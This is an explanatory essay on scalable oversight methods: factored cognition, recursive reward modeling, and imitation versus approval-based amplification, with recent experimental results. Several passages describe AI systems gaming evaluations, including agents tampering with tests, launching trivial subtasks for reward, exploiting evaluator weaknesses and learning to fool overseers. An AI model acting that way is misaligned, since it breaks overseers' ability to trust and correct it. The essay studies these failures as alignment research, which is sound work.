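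Isolating the helpers lowered accuracy somewhat, but it made the final answer depend more on the written reasoning. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning, the final answer changed about 34 percent of the time with separate contexts and about 10 percent of the time with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Misleading hints in the question, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, lowered accuracy by 3.6 points with separate contexts and 11.3 points with ordinary reasoning. This matters for imitating expert reasoning because people can trust a model based on its steps only if those steps produce the answer.

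More recent systems leave the splitting to the model. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long text in a programming environment, where the model can write code that cuts up the text and calls a model on the pieces. They varied how many levels of calls the system could make. One of their tasks requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a long list, and another asks questions about a collection of computer code. The scores are out of 100:

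| Model and task | Model alone | With code but no calls | One level of calls | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5, questions about code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions about code | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

GPT-5's improvement from 0.1 to 76 on the pairs task is only partly evidence for factored cognition, because more than half of it came from the programming environment, before the model delegated anything. Delegation added 32 points, but the test had only 20 questions. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, delegation made the answers about code worse. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model often made syntax errors, which spread through further levels of calls.

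Knowing how to split the problem also matters a great deal. On math problems made of interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 solved 26 percent alone, 5.6 percent with the recursive system, and 32 percent with the same system plus written hints on how to break up the problems. The people who wrote the hints did the expert's job from section 7.5. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model on 1,000 examples of a larger model splitting up tasks, which improved the small model's scores by a median of 28 percent on tasks unrelated to the examples. This is close to step 2 of Saunders's procedure, with a larger model in place of the human expert.

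A model can also learn to delegate by trial and error. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train one model both to do tasks and to pass parts of them to copies of itself. In a crafting game where each item requires other items, the model trained on medium-sized tasks and then solved 88 percent of the hard ones, compared with 20 percent for a model trained to work alone. On 50 web research questions, the delegating model succeeded 40 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the model working alone.

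The research questions were harder to split, because one subquestion usually depended on the answer to another. Only 1.6 percent of the delegated tasks ran at the same time as others, compared with 84 percent in the crafting game. On questions that both models could answer, the delegating model took 18 times as long as the other. Gandhi and colleagues note that the subtasks in their experiments are mostly smaller versions of the original task. Real projects often need different kinds of work, such as writing something and then checking it. When the researchers rewarded the model for the number of successful subtasks, it launched many easy, unnecessary ones, and its success rate fell sharply.

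Commercial products such as coding agents already delegated work in this way by 2026. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) let a GPT-5 coding agent write scripts that launch further agents, each with its own files and tools. Its score on 199 questions about long texts rose from 72 to 81 percent.

These systems differ in how much information they give helpers. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), each call starts with a fresh context and returns only its final answer to the caller. This is close to Ought's picture of helpers who don't know the whole problem. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes this approach working badly in a simulated college semester with 1,284 tasks, many of which depend on details from much earlier ones. Its system instead gives a helper a reference to the entire history. On one late task examined in the paper, it succeeded in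 all three attempts, while a system with ordinary helpers failed every time. The work still passes between agents, but the helper can look up anything in the entire history, so this is only weak evidence that small, independent contributions are enough.

Most of these experiments use long tasks with fairly obvious parts, more like judging a fantasy novel than judging machine code. They show that splitting tasks can work and that models can learn to do it, but they don't settle whether most hard problems can be split this way.

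### Flashes of insight

Stuhlmüller proposed testing factored cognition on hard puzzles that people sometimes give up on and then suddenly solve the next day, since nobody in a tree of 15-minute helpers can sleep on a problem. Leike and colleagues raise a related difficulty for imitation in general. An expert's crucial idea may come from an analogy with a problem in another field, and a record of what the expert did may not show where the idea came from.

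A short proof illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the task is to show that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² is less than 2 for every n. The obvious way to split the task is by induction. One helper proves the case n = 1, and another tries to show that if the claim holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. The first helper succeeds, but the second correctly reports failure, because a sum known only to be below 2 might exceed 2 when the next term is added.

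The solution is to prove the stronger claim that the sum is at most 2 − 1/n. The next term, 1/(n+1)², is smaller than the gap between 1/n and 1/(n+1), so the step from n to n + 1 now works. A helper who saw only the new claim, without knowing how the first attempt failed, would have no idea why anyone would want to prove it.

Supporters of factored cognition reply that the person in charge can ask about methods as well as about the problem. They could ask what to do when an induction step fails, learn that it sometimes helps to prove a stronger claim, and have helpers try several. The induction step for the bound 2 − 1/n² fails at n = 3, but the bound 2 − 1/n works. The group can therefore find the trick by searching, without anyone needing a flash of insight.

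They can also point out that one person who thinks about a problem for years is splitting it up too. That person works on one small question at a time, and each new question depends on what came before. The person has a memory that holds everything learned so far, including hunches that are hard to put into words. The tree has no such memory, so all of this has to be written down.

The reply works for the induction example because the trick is in the textbooks. A problem that needs a new concept is much harder, since the tree has to produce the method as well as apply it. The search also grows quickly. A proof that depends on six choices with ten options each has a million combinations to try. Ought was willing to accept trees of this size because distillation avoids having to run them in full. But the distilled model has to learn from correct answers to smaller questions, and it isn't obvious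 that a new concept can be built up this way.

Checking a finished proof is easier to split up than finding one. If every line is explicit, a helper can check a line by looking only at the few lines it depends on, without knowing how anyone found the proof. Ought's movie reviews show that evaluation doesn't always split this cleanly. But when a task is easier to check than to do, splitting up the evaluation may make more sense than splitting up the work, and recursive reward modeling does this.

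## Recursive reward modeling

Recursive reward modeling trains each agent on a user's evaluations of its results, which the user makes with help from agents they trained earlier. It builds on ordinary reward modeling, where an agent learns from a reward model's predictions of the user's judgments.

Leike and colleagues describe ordinary reward modeling as separating the "What?", which the reward model learns, from the "How?", which the agent learns. This spares the user the difficult job of working out which of many earlier actions caused a good or bad result, known as credit assignment. A user who likes a finished novel doesn't need to know whether it works because of a decision in chapter 2 or a cut in chapter 30. The separation also helps researchers find faults, because when an agent behaves badly they can check whether the reward model learned the wrong goal or the agent failed to pursue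 the right one.

### Agents that help to evaluate agents

Ordinary reward modeling stops working when the user can no longer evaluate the results. Leike and colleagues therefore propose to apply it recursively. The user first trains agent A₁ without help, on a task simple enough to judge. A₁ then helps the user evaluate A₂, and in general Aₖ₋₁ helps evaluate Aₖ. The helper might supply background information, summarize a large amount of data, interpret what happens inside Aₖ, or solve a subproblem for the user.

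In the fantasy novel example, the helper summarizes the plot and the development of the characters, checks the spelling and grammar, and assesses how well the prose flows. Each of these jobs covers one aspect of the book and takes far less text than a novel. Most educated people could do them. The paper leaves the number of levels open, but three levels could look like this:

| Agent | Its task | How the user evaluates it |
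|---|---|---|
| A₁ | Summarize a chapter | Read the chapter |
| A₂ | Summarize the whole plot | Compare the summary with A₁'s chapter summaries |
| A₃ | Write a novel | Read A₂'s plot summary and other reports |

The user gives the feedback in every row. A₂ only informs the user, who grades A₃. As the chain grows longer, though, the user relies on the helpers for a larger share of the work. Leike and colleagues expect users to leave more of the details to automated systems as they come to trust those systems. In practice, it might make more sense to train all the agents together, and they could even be copies of one model in different roles.

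The other example is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. A second agent reviews whether the experiments were done correctly, the findings are new and interesting, and the paper is clear and reports the results accurately. This is a harder case than the novel because a user who doesn't know the field can't easily check a reviewer's claim that a result is new.

Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modeling to a company in which managers only have to evaluate their direct reports, with help from other teams. The user teaches employees their jobs, teaches managers how to evaluate, and gives the chief executive instructions. If everyone is very competent, such a company can do work that no single person could do or even judge quickly. Real employees sometimes learn to impress their managers instead of doing their jobs well, and agents trained with recursive reward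 modeling could do the same.

### The two assumptions

The proposal assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues point out that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning models have learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, given enough labeled examples.

Wei Dai raised a problem with this in the comments under Vika's post. People's judgment is only known to be reliable in a narrow range of situations, and a powerful AI might change a user's surroundings so much that the user ends up outside that range. Wei Dai imagined a user whose values are sensible in familiar situations but partly random elsewhere. An agent that pursued those values in unfamiliar situations would count as aligned under a naive definition, but many people would find the outcome unacceptable. Leike agreed the problem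 was important but said it was outside the scope of the paper, which considers only how to align one agent with one user.

The other assumption is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. "Easier" can mean that it takes less work or fewer insights. The recursion depends on this assumption, because helping to evaluate a task has to be simpler than doing it.

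Many tasks are easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, written after he had moved to OpenAI, adds that it is much easier to compare smartphones than to build a better one. He also discusses peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time, compared with the 62.5 percent expected if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, so the reviews provide real but limited information.

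Leike and colleagues note an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. Suppose the question is whether 8,633 is prime and the agent answers "no". To evaluate that answer, the user has to work it out too. Leike and colleagues respond that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. The agent could add that 89 × 97 = 8,633, which the user can check with one multiplication.

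The reply works less well for 8,641, which is prime. The simplest explanation is that none of the 24 primes below 93 divides it, and checking this takes as many divisions as answering the question. So asking for an explanation only helps if there is one that the user can follow and that is short enough to check.

Leike later gave more exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very hard to tell whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Code that might be malicious is also hard to review, because the reviewer can't safely run it. Rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a well-hidden flaw.

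Leike also discusses a hypothetical AI system that predicts biological processes very well but can't explain its predictions to people. It designs a drug, and human trials wouldn't reveal side effects that take many years to appear. A helper of similar ability wouldn't enable the user to judge the drug. Leike concedes that recursive reward modeling wouldn't work well here unless the safety margin was large enough to learn from real-world outcomes. When an agent can't provide evidence for its work, he would throw the work out. This is safer than trusting it, but some of the discarded work will be correct, and people may have to do those tasks themselves.

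### What is 1+2+3+4?

In recursive reward modeling, the agent just tries to achieve what the user wants, and only the evaluation of its work is decomposed. The method is easy to confuse with imitating expert reasoning, which also involves decomposition. An anonymous reader in the same comment thread asked how an agent would handle the question "what is 1+2+3+4?", imagining that it would split the question into 1 + 2, 3 + 4 and the sum of the two results. Leike replied that this sounded like an example of imitating expert reasoning.

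Suppose the agent answers 10. The user doesn't prescribe a method, so the agent may have added the numbers from left to right, paired 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, or memorized the answer. To check the answer, the user might ask a helper for 1 + 2 and for 3 + 4. The same subquestions can come up in imitating expert reasoning, where the model learns to copy them as steps. In recursive reward modeling, the user asks them to evaluate the answer, and the agent that gave it receives only a reward. The agent may still split up its own task if that works well, but the training doesn't require this.

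Users can also give feedback on how an agent reached a result, but this is optional, and Leike and colleagues note that it may be difficult if the agent's workings are hard to interpret. The method is poorly suited to sums, since checking one takes about as much work as doing it.

### A plan and its largest weakness

Leike then gave an example that does fit. One agent, the planner, proposes a plan x. A helper points out y, the largest weakness it can find in the plan. The user decides whether y is a weakness and how serious it is, and judges the plan on that basis. If the verdict is pass or fail, we can write φ(x, y) for "plan x passes when the user considers weakness y". The planner wins if φ(x, y) is true; otherwise the helper wins.

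For example, a small company wants to move its files to a new server:

| Plan (x) | "The copy might fail" | "Staff can't work on Monday" | "It costs too much" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy everything on Friday night, then wipe the old server | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Close the office for a week and check every file | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Copy everything on Friday night and keep the old server for a month | Passes | Passes | Passes |

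The planner needs a row with no failures. In logical notation, the statement that such a row exists is ∃x∀y φ(x, y), or "there is a plan x that passes for every weakness y". The last plan makes this statement true. The order of "there is" and "for every" matters because, without the last plan, every weakness would still have some plan that passes, but no single plan would pass for all of them.

The user checks only one cell of the table, the one for the planner's chosen plan and the helper's chosen weakness. This saves a lot of work, but it gives the right verdict only if the helper finds a failing cell whenever the row contains one. If the helper objects to the first plan because of Monday, the plan passes and the company may lose its files.

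This is where the analogy with complexity theory comes from, which Leike and colleagues took from the debate paper. The two methods have a similar structure, although Leike mentions that in recursive reward modeling the human is more closely involved and the agents aren't limited to text. Without a helper, the pattern is just ∃x φ(x), where the agent proposes x and the user checks whether φ(x) holds. Problems in the class NP work like this, because anyone can check a proposed solution quickly even if finding one is hard. An example is finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. If there are roads between all pairs of 20 towns, there are about 60 quadrillion round trips. When some roads are missing, it may be hard to find a trip that works, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following its 20 roads.

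Adding a helper gives problems of the form "there is an x such that for all y", and each further level adds another "there is" or "for all", in alternation. Computer scientists believe these classes of problems are harder than NP. A user who can only check one simple thing could therefore supervise agents on much harder problems, at least if the agents played perfectly.

Leike and colleagues support their assumption about evaluation by pointing out that most computer scientists believe some problems are easy to check but hard to solve (the conjecture that P is not equal to NP). This makes the assumption plausible for some formal problems, but it doesn't show that writing novels or designing transit systems is like solving those problems. Leike and colleagues also note that mathematicians can write nearly every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternations, which suggests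 that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. However, many of those statements are about infinitely many numbers, while the comparison with NP requires short proposals and quick checks, so being able to write a problem in this form doesn't make it practical to train an agent on it.

Christiano explained in the thread that the analogy is loose because training doesn't find the best possible action at each step. Finding the action with the highest reward is NP-complete for a general reward function, which means it is as hard as any problem in NP. If the reward function can itself consult an oracle, an imaginary device that solves NP problems instantly, the task moves up to a harder class, written NP^NP, and so on. A real helper instead finds weaknesses that are often good enough to win. The condition "for every weakness" then covers only the weaknesses this helper can find, which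 may make the test much weaker.

### What the recursion needs

Leike and colleagues say that each helper's task has to be simpler and in a narrower domain than the task of the agent it helps to evaluate. Summarizing a plot clearly meets this condition, but reviewing a research paper may not, because a reviewer sometimes has to repeat an experiment to check whether it was done correctly.

The user also has to divide the evaluation so that it covers every aspect of the result. If nobody assesses some aspect, training can push it in any direction. For example, a novelist agent whose helpers check everything except originality might learn to copy successful books. *Veritas* (2026), which is about programs that check agents' work, describes a customer service agent that has to give a refund. Company policy also requires the agent to ask for confirmation first and report back afterwards. These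 rules aren't in the task description, so an evaluator who goes only by the description will miss both.

Leike and colleagues hope that the method can help with this too. One agent could propose a way to split up an evaluation, and another could point out what the split leaves out, though the second agent may overlook the same thing as everyone else. The user could also learn from real-world results, but these can arrive too late. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) makes the related point that, in programming, people often can't say everything they expect until they see a result that violates one of their expectations.

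Finally, errors must not build up from one agent to the next. Leike and colleagues treat this as an open question and suggest using groups of agents that can outvote a mistaken member, or training agents to look for mistakes. If errors stay within limits and each round of reward modeling produces an aligned agent, the safety argument is an induction, as it is for iterated amplification.

A low average error rate may not be enough, because training selects for whatever scores best. Suppose 1 in 100 draft research papers contains invented data that the helper can't detect and that makes the results look better. The helper judges the other 99 percent of drafts correctly, but if training selects the highest-rated draft out of 100, it will usually select a fraudulent one.

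The errors could also convince everyone in the chain. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described a helper that points out bugs in code, which people are bad at finding but can often recognize when shown. Podcast host Daniel Filan asked what would happen if the user accidentally trained the helper to write criticisms that only sound good. The user and this helper would then train the next one together, and would get even better at picking out criticisms that sound good. Leike called this one of the key things to figure out. He wanted to measure it by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing whether the oversight caught it. Early results didn't settle whether such helpers make people more accurate, since Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported an improvement too small to distinguish from noise.

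### Is evaluating still easier?

The assumption about evaluation was mostly an intuition in 2018. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test it on language models, and whether it holds depends a lot on the kind of task.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to recognize the right cure before they could name it, but with enough training they usually became good at both. When they were then trained on a different answer, the models gave the new answer but accepted both as correct. A helper in that state would approve an outdated claim. However, recognizing a fact is very different from judging a transit system, and Davidson and colleagues distinguish gaps in factual knowledge from gaps in computation and in taste.

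Mathematical proofs are closer to the tasks that Leike and colleagues had in mind. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge proofs of olympiad problems that human experts had graded. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so guessing scores 50 percent. The weakest judge, the small open model Qwen3.5-35B, scored 76.6 percent, and the best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 87.7 percent. The models differ much more in how well they solve such problems. The smaller gap in judging is encouraging for recursive reward modeling, where a weaker agent helps to evaluate a stronger one.

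The models' mistakes are less encouraging. Some judges repeated a flawed argument and accepted it. Others filled a gap in the proof with their own reasoning without noticing it. Splitting up the evaluation helped or hurt depending on how the researchers did it. Models told to grade strictly step by step rejected many correct proofs, perhaps because they missed something elsewhere in the proof that resolved an apparent problem. A better method combined 12 judgments, 5 from a general prompt and 7 from prompts that each told the model to check for something different, and accepted a proof if at least 8 were favorable. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5 to 85.2 percent on one set of proofs.

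*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes another difficulty with unfinished proofs. A grader that can't solve the problem can't tell whether a gap is minor or fatal. A new idea that is real progress may lower the score because it reveals new obstacles to the grader. Training would then discourage the agent from pursuing it.

Researchers studying code have reached nearly opposite conclusions. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated reviewer at OpenAI that found a large share of the serious bugs people had already confirmed, using a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. Showing that a change is wrong may take only a few well-chosen checks, while writing a correct one often takes a broad search. But when the researchers gave the reviewer less computation, its performance fell faster on code written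 by a model than on code written by people. The test also couldn't measure how many bugs everyone had missed.

The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's models, argues that for coding agents, reliably checking code is now harder than writing it, a reversal of the old intuition. In its experiments, agents passed tests by looking up the published fix or tampering with the tests. After the team filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored the agents' actions, the share of tasks "solved" by cheating fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. Better evaluation worked, but it had to cover the agents' behavior as well as the finished code. The team expects stronger agents to find new loopholes, so the evaluator has to keep improving.

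The two findings are compatible. A reviewer can reject a piece of code after finding one real bug, like the single weakness y in Leike's example, but needs to know that the code has no serious bugs before approving it. An agent in training keeps searching for the bugs that the reviewer misses.

Models also have trouble writing programs that check other agents' work. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that such programs accepted between 21.1 and 70.2 percent of valid solutions, depending on the model that wrote them, and rejected between 79.2 and 96.3 percent of invalid ones. On hard tasks, even a fairly low error rate can mean that most rewards go to wrong answers. For example, if only 10 of an agent's 100 attempts are valid, a program that accepts half of the valid solutions and a tenth of the invalid ones will accept 5 valid solutions and 9 invalid ones. A helper in recursive reward modeling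 has an easier job than a model writing such a program, because the helper sees the finished work and a person makes the final judgment, while the program has to handle solutions that don't exist yet.

Proofs and code have fairly clear standards, but the recursion is most needed for tasks that are both hard and fuzzy, such as deciding which research is worth doing. There is little evidence of how well it works on them. Leike (2026), by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his team had spent a good part of 2025 on such tasks without much progress. They didn't really know why, but their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had labels didn't benefit from reasoning, so their techniques had little to add.

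## Learning by imitation or by reward

Imitating expert reasoning and recursive reward modeling both rely on a person working with copies of an agent. They differ most in how they train the next agent: imitating expert reasoning trains it to give the answers that team would give, while recursive reward modeling trains it to give answers the team would rate highly. Versions of iterated amplification differ in the same way.

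### Three ways to learn from the same team

Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, written at MIRI, uses one notation for all of these methods. Amp(M) is the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M. It is the same kind of team that Christiano and colleagues called Amplify^H(X). Three of the proposals then differ in how M learns from Amp(M):

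- In imitative amplification, M learns to imitate Amp(M).
- In approval-based amplification, M learns to maximize the approval of Amp(M). H rates M's answers with M's help, and M learns to get high ratings.
- In recursive reward modeling, M learns to maximize its total reward over a whole task, according to a reward model trained on feedback from Amp(M).

In all three, the improved M then becomes H's helper for the next round.

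Hubinger describes recursive reward modeling in this way by treating the agents A₁, A₂ and so on as one model at different stages of training. Leike and colleagues also allow separate models for different jobs. Hubinger adds a check for deceptive or catastrophic behavior to each proposal, but the checks are similar enough to leave out here.

### An answer the overseer never gives

Suppose a city asks how to shorten journeys across its river. The overseer is a person with several copies of M. Asked many times, this overseer gives two different answers, and would rate a third answer higher than either:

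| Answer | How often the overseer gives it | Score if the overseer sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A: Add a bus lane to the bridge | 70% | 7 |
| B: Run more ferries | 30% | 6 |
| C: Close one of the roads to the bridge | Never | 9 |

Imitation usually trains M to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the overseer's answer. The average loss is −0.7 ln p(A) − 0.3 ln p(B), which is lowest when p(A) = 0.7 and p(B) = 0.3. If M then moved 10 percent of its probability to C, taking it from A and B in proportion, the loss would rise from 0.61 to 0.72. M therefore learns to give answer A 70 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C never, for an average score of 6.7.

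Under approval, M trains to maximize 7p(A) + 6p(B) + 9p(C). The maximum is at p(C) = 1, so M learns to always output C and scores 9. How often the overseer would have said A or B makes no difference. The size of C's lead doesn't matter either, since M would also learn to always output C if C scored 7.1.

Recursive reward modeling gives the same result as approval here, because the task is a single answer, provided the reward model predicts the score for C correctly. If nobody has ever shown the overseer a road closure, that prediction is a guess, and M will exploit it if it is too high.

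These are the results of unlimited training. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try C before it can be rewarded for it. If M started out producing only A and B, it would settle on A. Language models usually give even strange answers a small probability, so M will probably try C if training runs long enough.

Closing a road can, surprisingly, shorten journeys, because when all drivers choose the quickest route for themselves, an extra road can slow everyone down (Braess's paradox). Perhaps nobody in the overseer's team thought of closing a road, but H can follow the explanation and check it with a traffic model. In that case M has produced a better idea than the overseer had. Hubinger points out that if people are much better at recognizing good ideas than at coming up with them, approval should produce more capable systems than imitation.

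Now suppose the paradox doesn't apply to this city's roads, but M's explanation makes it sound as if it does. The overseer still gives C a score of 9, but C is now an exploit. Hubinger notes that a compelling bad idea does less damage if it fails quickly, because people notice the problem. If the failure takes a long time to appear, approval-based training looks better than it is. The city could reopen a road after a month, but it would have to live with a badly designed transit system for decades.

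Whether C is worth the risk depends on how often such answers are real improvements. Suppose C is worth 9 if the argument holds and 2 if it doesn't, while the scores for A and B are accurate. C then beats the imitating model's average of 6.7 only if the argument holds more than about 67 percent of the time. A suggestion from an honest traffic engineer might meet that threshold, but an answer that training selected for its high score is less likely to, because the same training also favors answers that the overseer mistakenly scores too high.

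Imitation can also fail if M isn't capable enough to copy the overseer. Suppose a driver avoids a tree by steering left half the time and right half the time. A simple model that learns the average will steer straight into the tree, even though this is as close as it can get to both demonstrations. Rating the result would immediately discourage this.

### Saunders's convergence argument

In *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, Saunders (posting as William_S, 2019) argued that the two kinds of training are not so different in principle. Saunders called the current model M1 and its amplified version M2, and compared two ways of training on a question Y.

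The update that Saunders called imitation starts with M1's own answer. It samples other possible answers, uses M2 to evaluate each one, and keeps the best one so far. It then makes the model more likely to give the best answer it found.

The other update uses REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. M1 gives an answer X to a question Y, and M2 scores it. The model's parameters then move in the direction M2("How good is answer X to Y?") × ∇log p(X), where p(X) is the probability that the model gives X. The higher the score, the more the update raises that probability.

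With perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both updates converge to the answer that M2 scores highest. In the bridge example, the first update might start with A (scored 7), reject B (6), switch to C (9) and train the model to say C. REINFORCE also converges to C once the model has tried it often enough.

Wei Dai replied that this was a strange thing for imitation to do. An imitating model should give the answer M2 would give. If M2 searches through only a few answers, perhaps for safety, the model should copy that limit rather than search for an answer M2 would score higher. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that both schemes sounded like reinforcement learning. He described the first as random search combined with gradient updates, which would work equally well with any reward function in place of M2's scores. For imitation, he suggested asking M2 to answer many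 questions and training the model on those answers. A model trained this way would answer the bridge question with A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent.

Saunders answered that the person being imitated may do anything, including search through all possible answers for the one that scores highest. An overseer who did that would always say C, and so would a model that copied this overseer. But this is a different overseer from the one in the table. So imitation and approval agree when the overseer already looks for the answer it would rate highest, but they can disagree otherwise.

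The reply does raise a problem for imitation. If people in the amplified system search for highly rated answers, the model will copy what they find, including any exploits. Saunders thought people could be told to search only a little. But Saunders also thought that someone would first have to work out what kind of limited search is safe, and that limiting search might be hard to do without making the system less capable.

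Wei Dai had also asked what would happen if M2 had weaknesses that some unusual answer could exploit. Over a long training run, the model would eventually produce such an answer, get a high score and learn to repeat it. Saunders agreed, and thought both versions had this problem. One hope was that M2 could evaluate each new answer with more computing power than the last, so that exploits would stop working. Another was that M2 could reject anything doubtful, though it would also reject many good answers. Saunders said both hopes still had "IOU status".

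Wei Dai suggested quantilization as an alternative to maximizing the score. A quantilizer ranks the answers a trusted system might give and picks at random from the highest-scoring ones. Suppose an imitating model answers C once in a thousand times, and the top tenth of its answers contains every C and is otherwise all A. A quantilizer that picks from this tenth would answer C 1 percent of the time and A 99 percent. C would come up ten times as often as before but would still be rare, whether it was an exploit or a good idea.

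### What Christiano had in mind

Christiano commented that he usually mentioned reinforcement learning as the intended method for distillation. This fits what the October 2018 paper suggested for important applications.

Shah wondered why this would need reinforcement learning, since that is usually a way to solve credit assignment and here the overseer rates an answer immediately. Christiano explained that a model writes its answer one word at a time. Shah restated this as a game in which each move adds a word and only the last move earns a reward, the overseer's rating of the whole answer.

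Christiano also pointed out that reinforcement learning can be used to imitate people. An algorithm can infer from a person's behavior what reward they seem to be pursuing, then train an agent on that reward. So we can't tell from the name of the algorithm whether M will say C. That depends on whether M is trained to match the overseer's answers or to get high ratings from the overseer.

Training on ratings can also come close to imitation. Hubinger notes that H could rate M's answer by how close it is to what H would have done before seeing it, which might make HCH the limit of approval-based training again. The two methods still differ when the overseer's answers vary. Suppose the overseer answers A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, and M scores 1 for matching the overseer's answer and 0 otherwise. M does best by always answering A, which matches 70 percent of the time, while answering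 A and B in the overseer's proportions would match only 58 percent of the time.

### The limits of training

With unlimited training, imitative amplification approaches HCH, the tree of people consulting people. Hubinger argues that because the tree contains only people, whom someone can choose and instruct, it should be possible to ensure that all the optimization comes from them.

Approval-based amplification leads to a tree in which people alternate with models. The newest model M maximizes the approval of H working with an earlier model M′. M′ learned to maximize the approval of H working with a still earlier model M″, and so on down to the oldest model. For recursive reward modeling, Hubinger draws the same tree but replaces approval with the reward that perfect reward modeling would produce.

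Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee that either of these trees is aligned. It isn't clear what a model trained to maximize approval would do in the limit, and these trees contain many such models. If M′ has learned to fool its overseer, H would be relying on its help to judge M.

This is a good reason to think HCH is easier to analyze, but a weaker reason to think it is safe. The people in HCH can still search for persuasive answers or carry out programs they don't understand. A trained model also never reaches the limit, so it may behave differently from HCH on questions unlike those in its training.

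Trees that contain models have a capability advantage over HCH, which can't use an idea that none of its people would think of. A model trained on ratings might produce such an idea. Recursive reward modeling can also teach long-term strategies that single ratings wouldn't encourage. However, Hubinger warns that if the models in such a tree have different goals for the final output, they may compete to control it.

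Approval also has mixed effects on oversight. It rewards M for fooling H, so M may become more likely to hide facts when H inspects it. But it also trains M to provide information that H finds useful, which could make H better at inspecting the next model.

### Planning ahead and paying for feedback

For a single answer, approval-based amplification and recursive reward modeling aim at the same thing. They come apart on tasks with several steps. Suppose an agent first writes a checklist for a report and then writes the report, which an evaluator grades with that checklist:

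| Checklist | Score for the checklist | Score for the report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Easy | 7 | 10 | 17 |

An agent that maximizes the total score learns to write an easy checklist, while one that maximizes only the score for its current step writes the demanding checklist, which scores 8 instead of 7. Researchers call training on only the current step's score "myopic". Approval-based amplification is myopic, but recursive reward modeling usually isn't.

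Myopic training requires someone to know which steps are worth rewarding. Leike and colleagues say that it moves the burden of credit assignment from the agent to the user, who also becomes responsible for avoiding bad long-term consequences. The user still doesn't need to be able to perform the task. A person who can't do a backflip could teach an agent to do one by rewarding the right movements, but they would have to recognize which movements lead to a backflip. With imitation, the expert also has to know how to do the task.

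| | Imitative amplification | Approval-based amplification | Recursive reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| M learns to produce | What Amp(M) would answer | What Amp(M) rates highest | Results that earn the most reward over a task |
| Limit of training | HCH | People and approval-trained models | People and reward-trained models |
| Who works out which steps matter | The expert | The person who rates each step | The learning algorithm |
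| Where planning comes from | The expert's own plans | The rater's view of what will help later | The search for reward |
| Main cost | Expert demonstrations | Ratings of many steps | Many attempts by the agent |

Leike and colleagues note that non-experts can often give feedback, while demonstrations have to come from experts. They didn't know which method would need more data, so it isn't clear which costs less.

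Hubinger suggests that a person's approval may carry more information than a simple measure of how far M's answer is from a demonstration. But a language model could make that measure much more informative. Hubinger expects imitation of human language to be competitive for tasks such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. If the most valuable uses of AI are tasks like general decision-making, the limits of imitation may not matter much.

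### Rewarding steps or outcomes

The closest experimental evidence compares feedback on each step of a solution, called process supervision, with feedback on the final result, called outcome supervision. This comparison differs slightly from imitation versus reward, because copying an expert's worked solution and rewarding each step both supervise the process. Few of these experiments include a person with AI helpers, so they test the training signals more than the full proposals.

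In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a DeepMind language model on grade-school math. One version imitated complete solutions written by people. Another started from a few examples, then generated its own solutions and trained on those with the right final answer. Both versions chose their final answers by majority vote among 96 attempts.

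The two versions gave wrong answers about equally often, 22.3 percent of the time for imitation and 23.5 percent for outcome supervision. Outcome supervision needed much less labeling, only a number for each question instead of a full solution. But its reasoning was worse, with mistakes in 19.8 percent of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 11.4 percent for imitation. The people checking the steps disagreed enough to make these last two figures uncertain.

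The outcome-trained model was rewarded only for its final answers. On a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days, it correctly answered 12, but its reasoning included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

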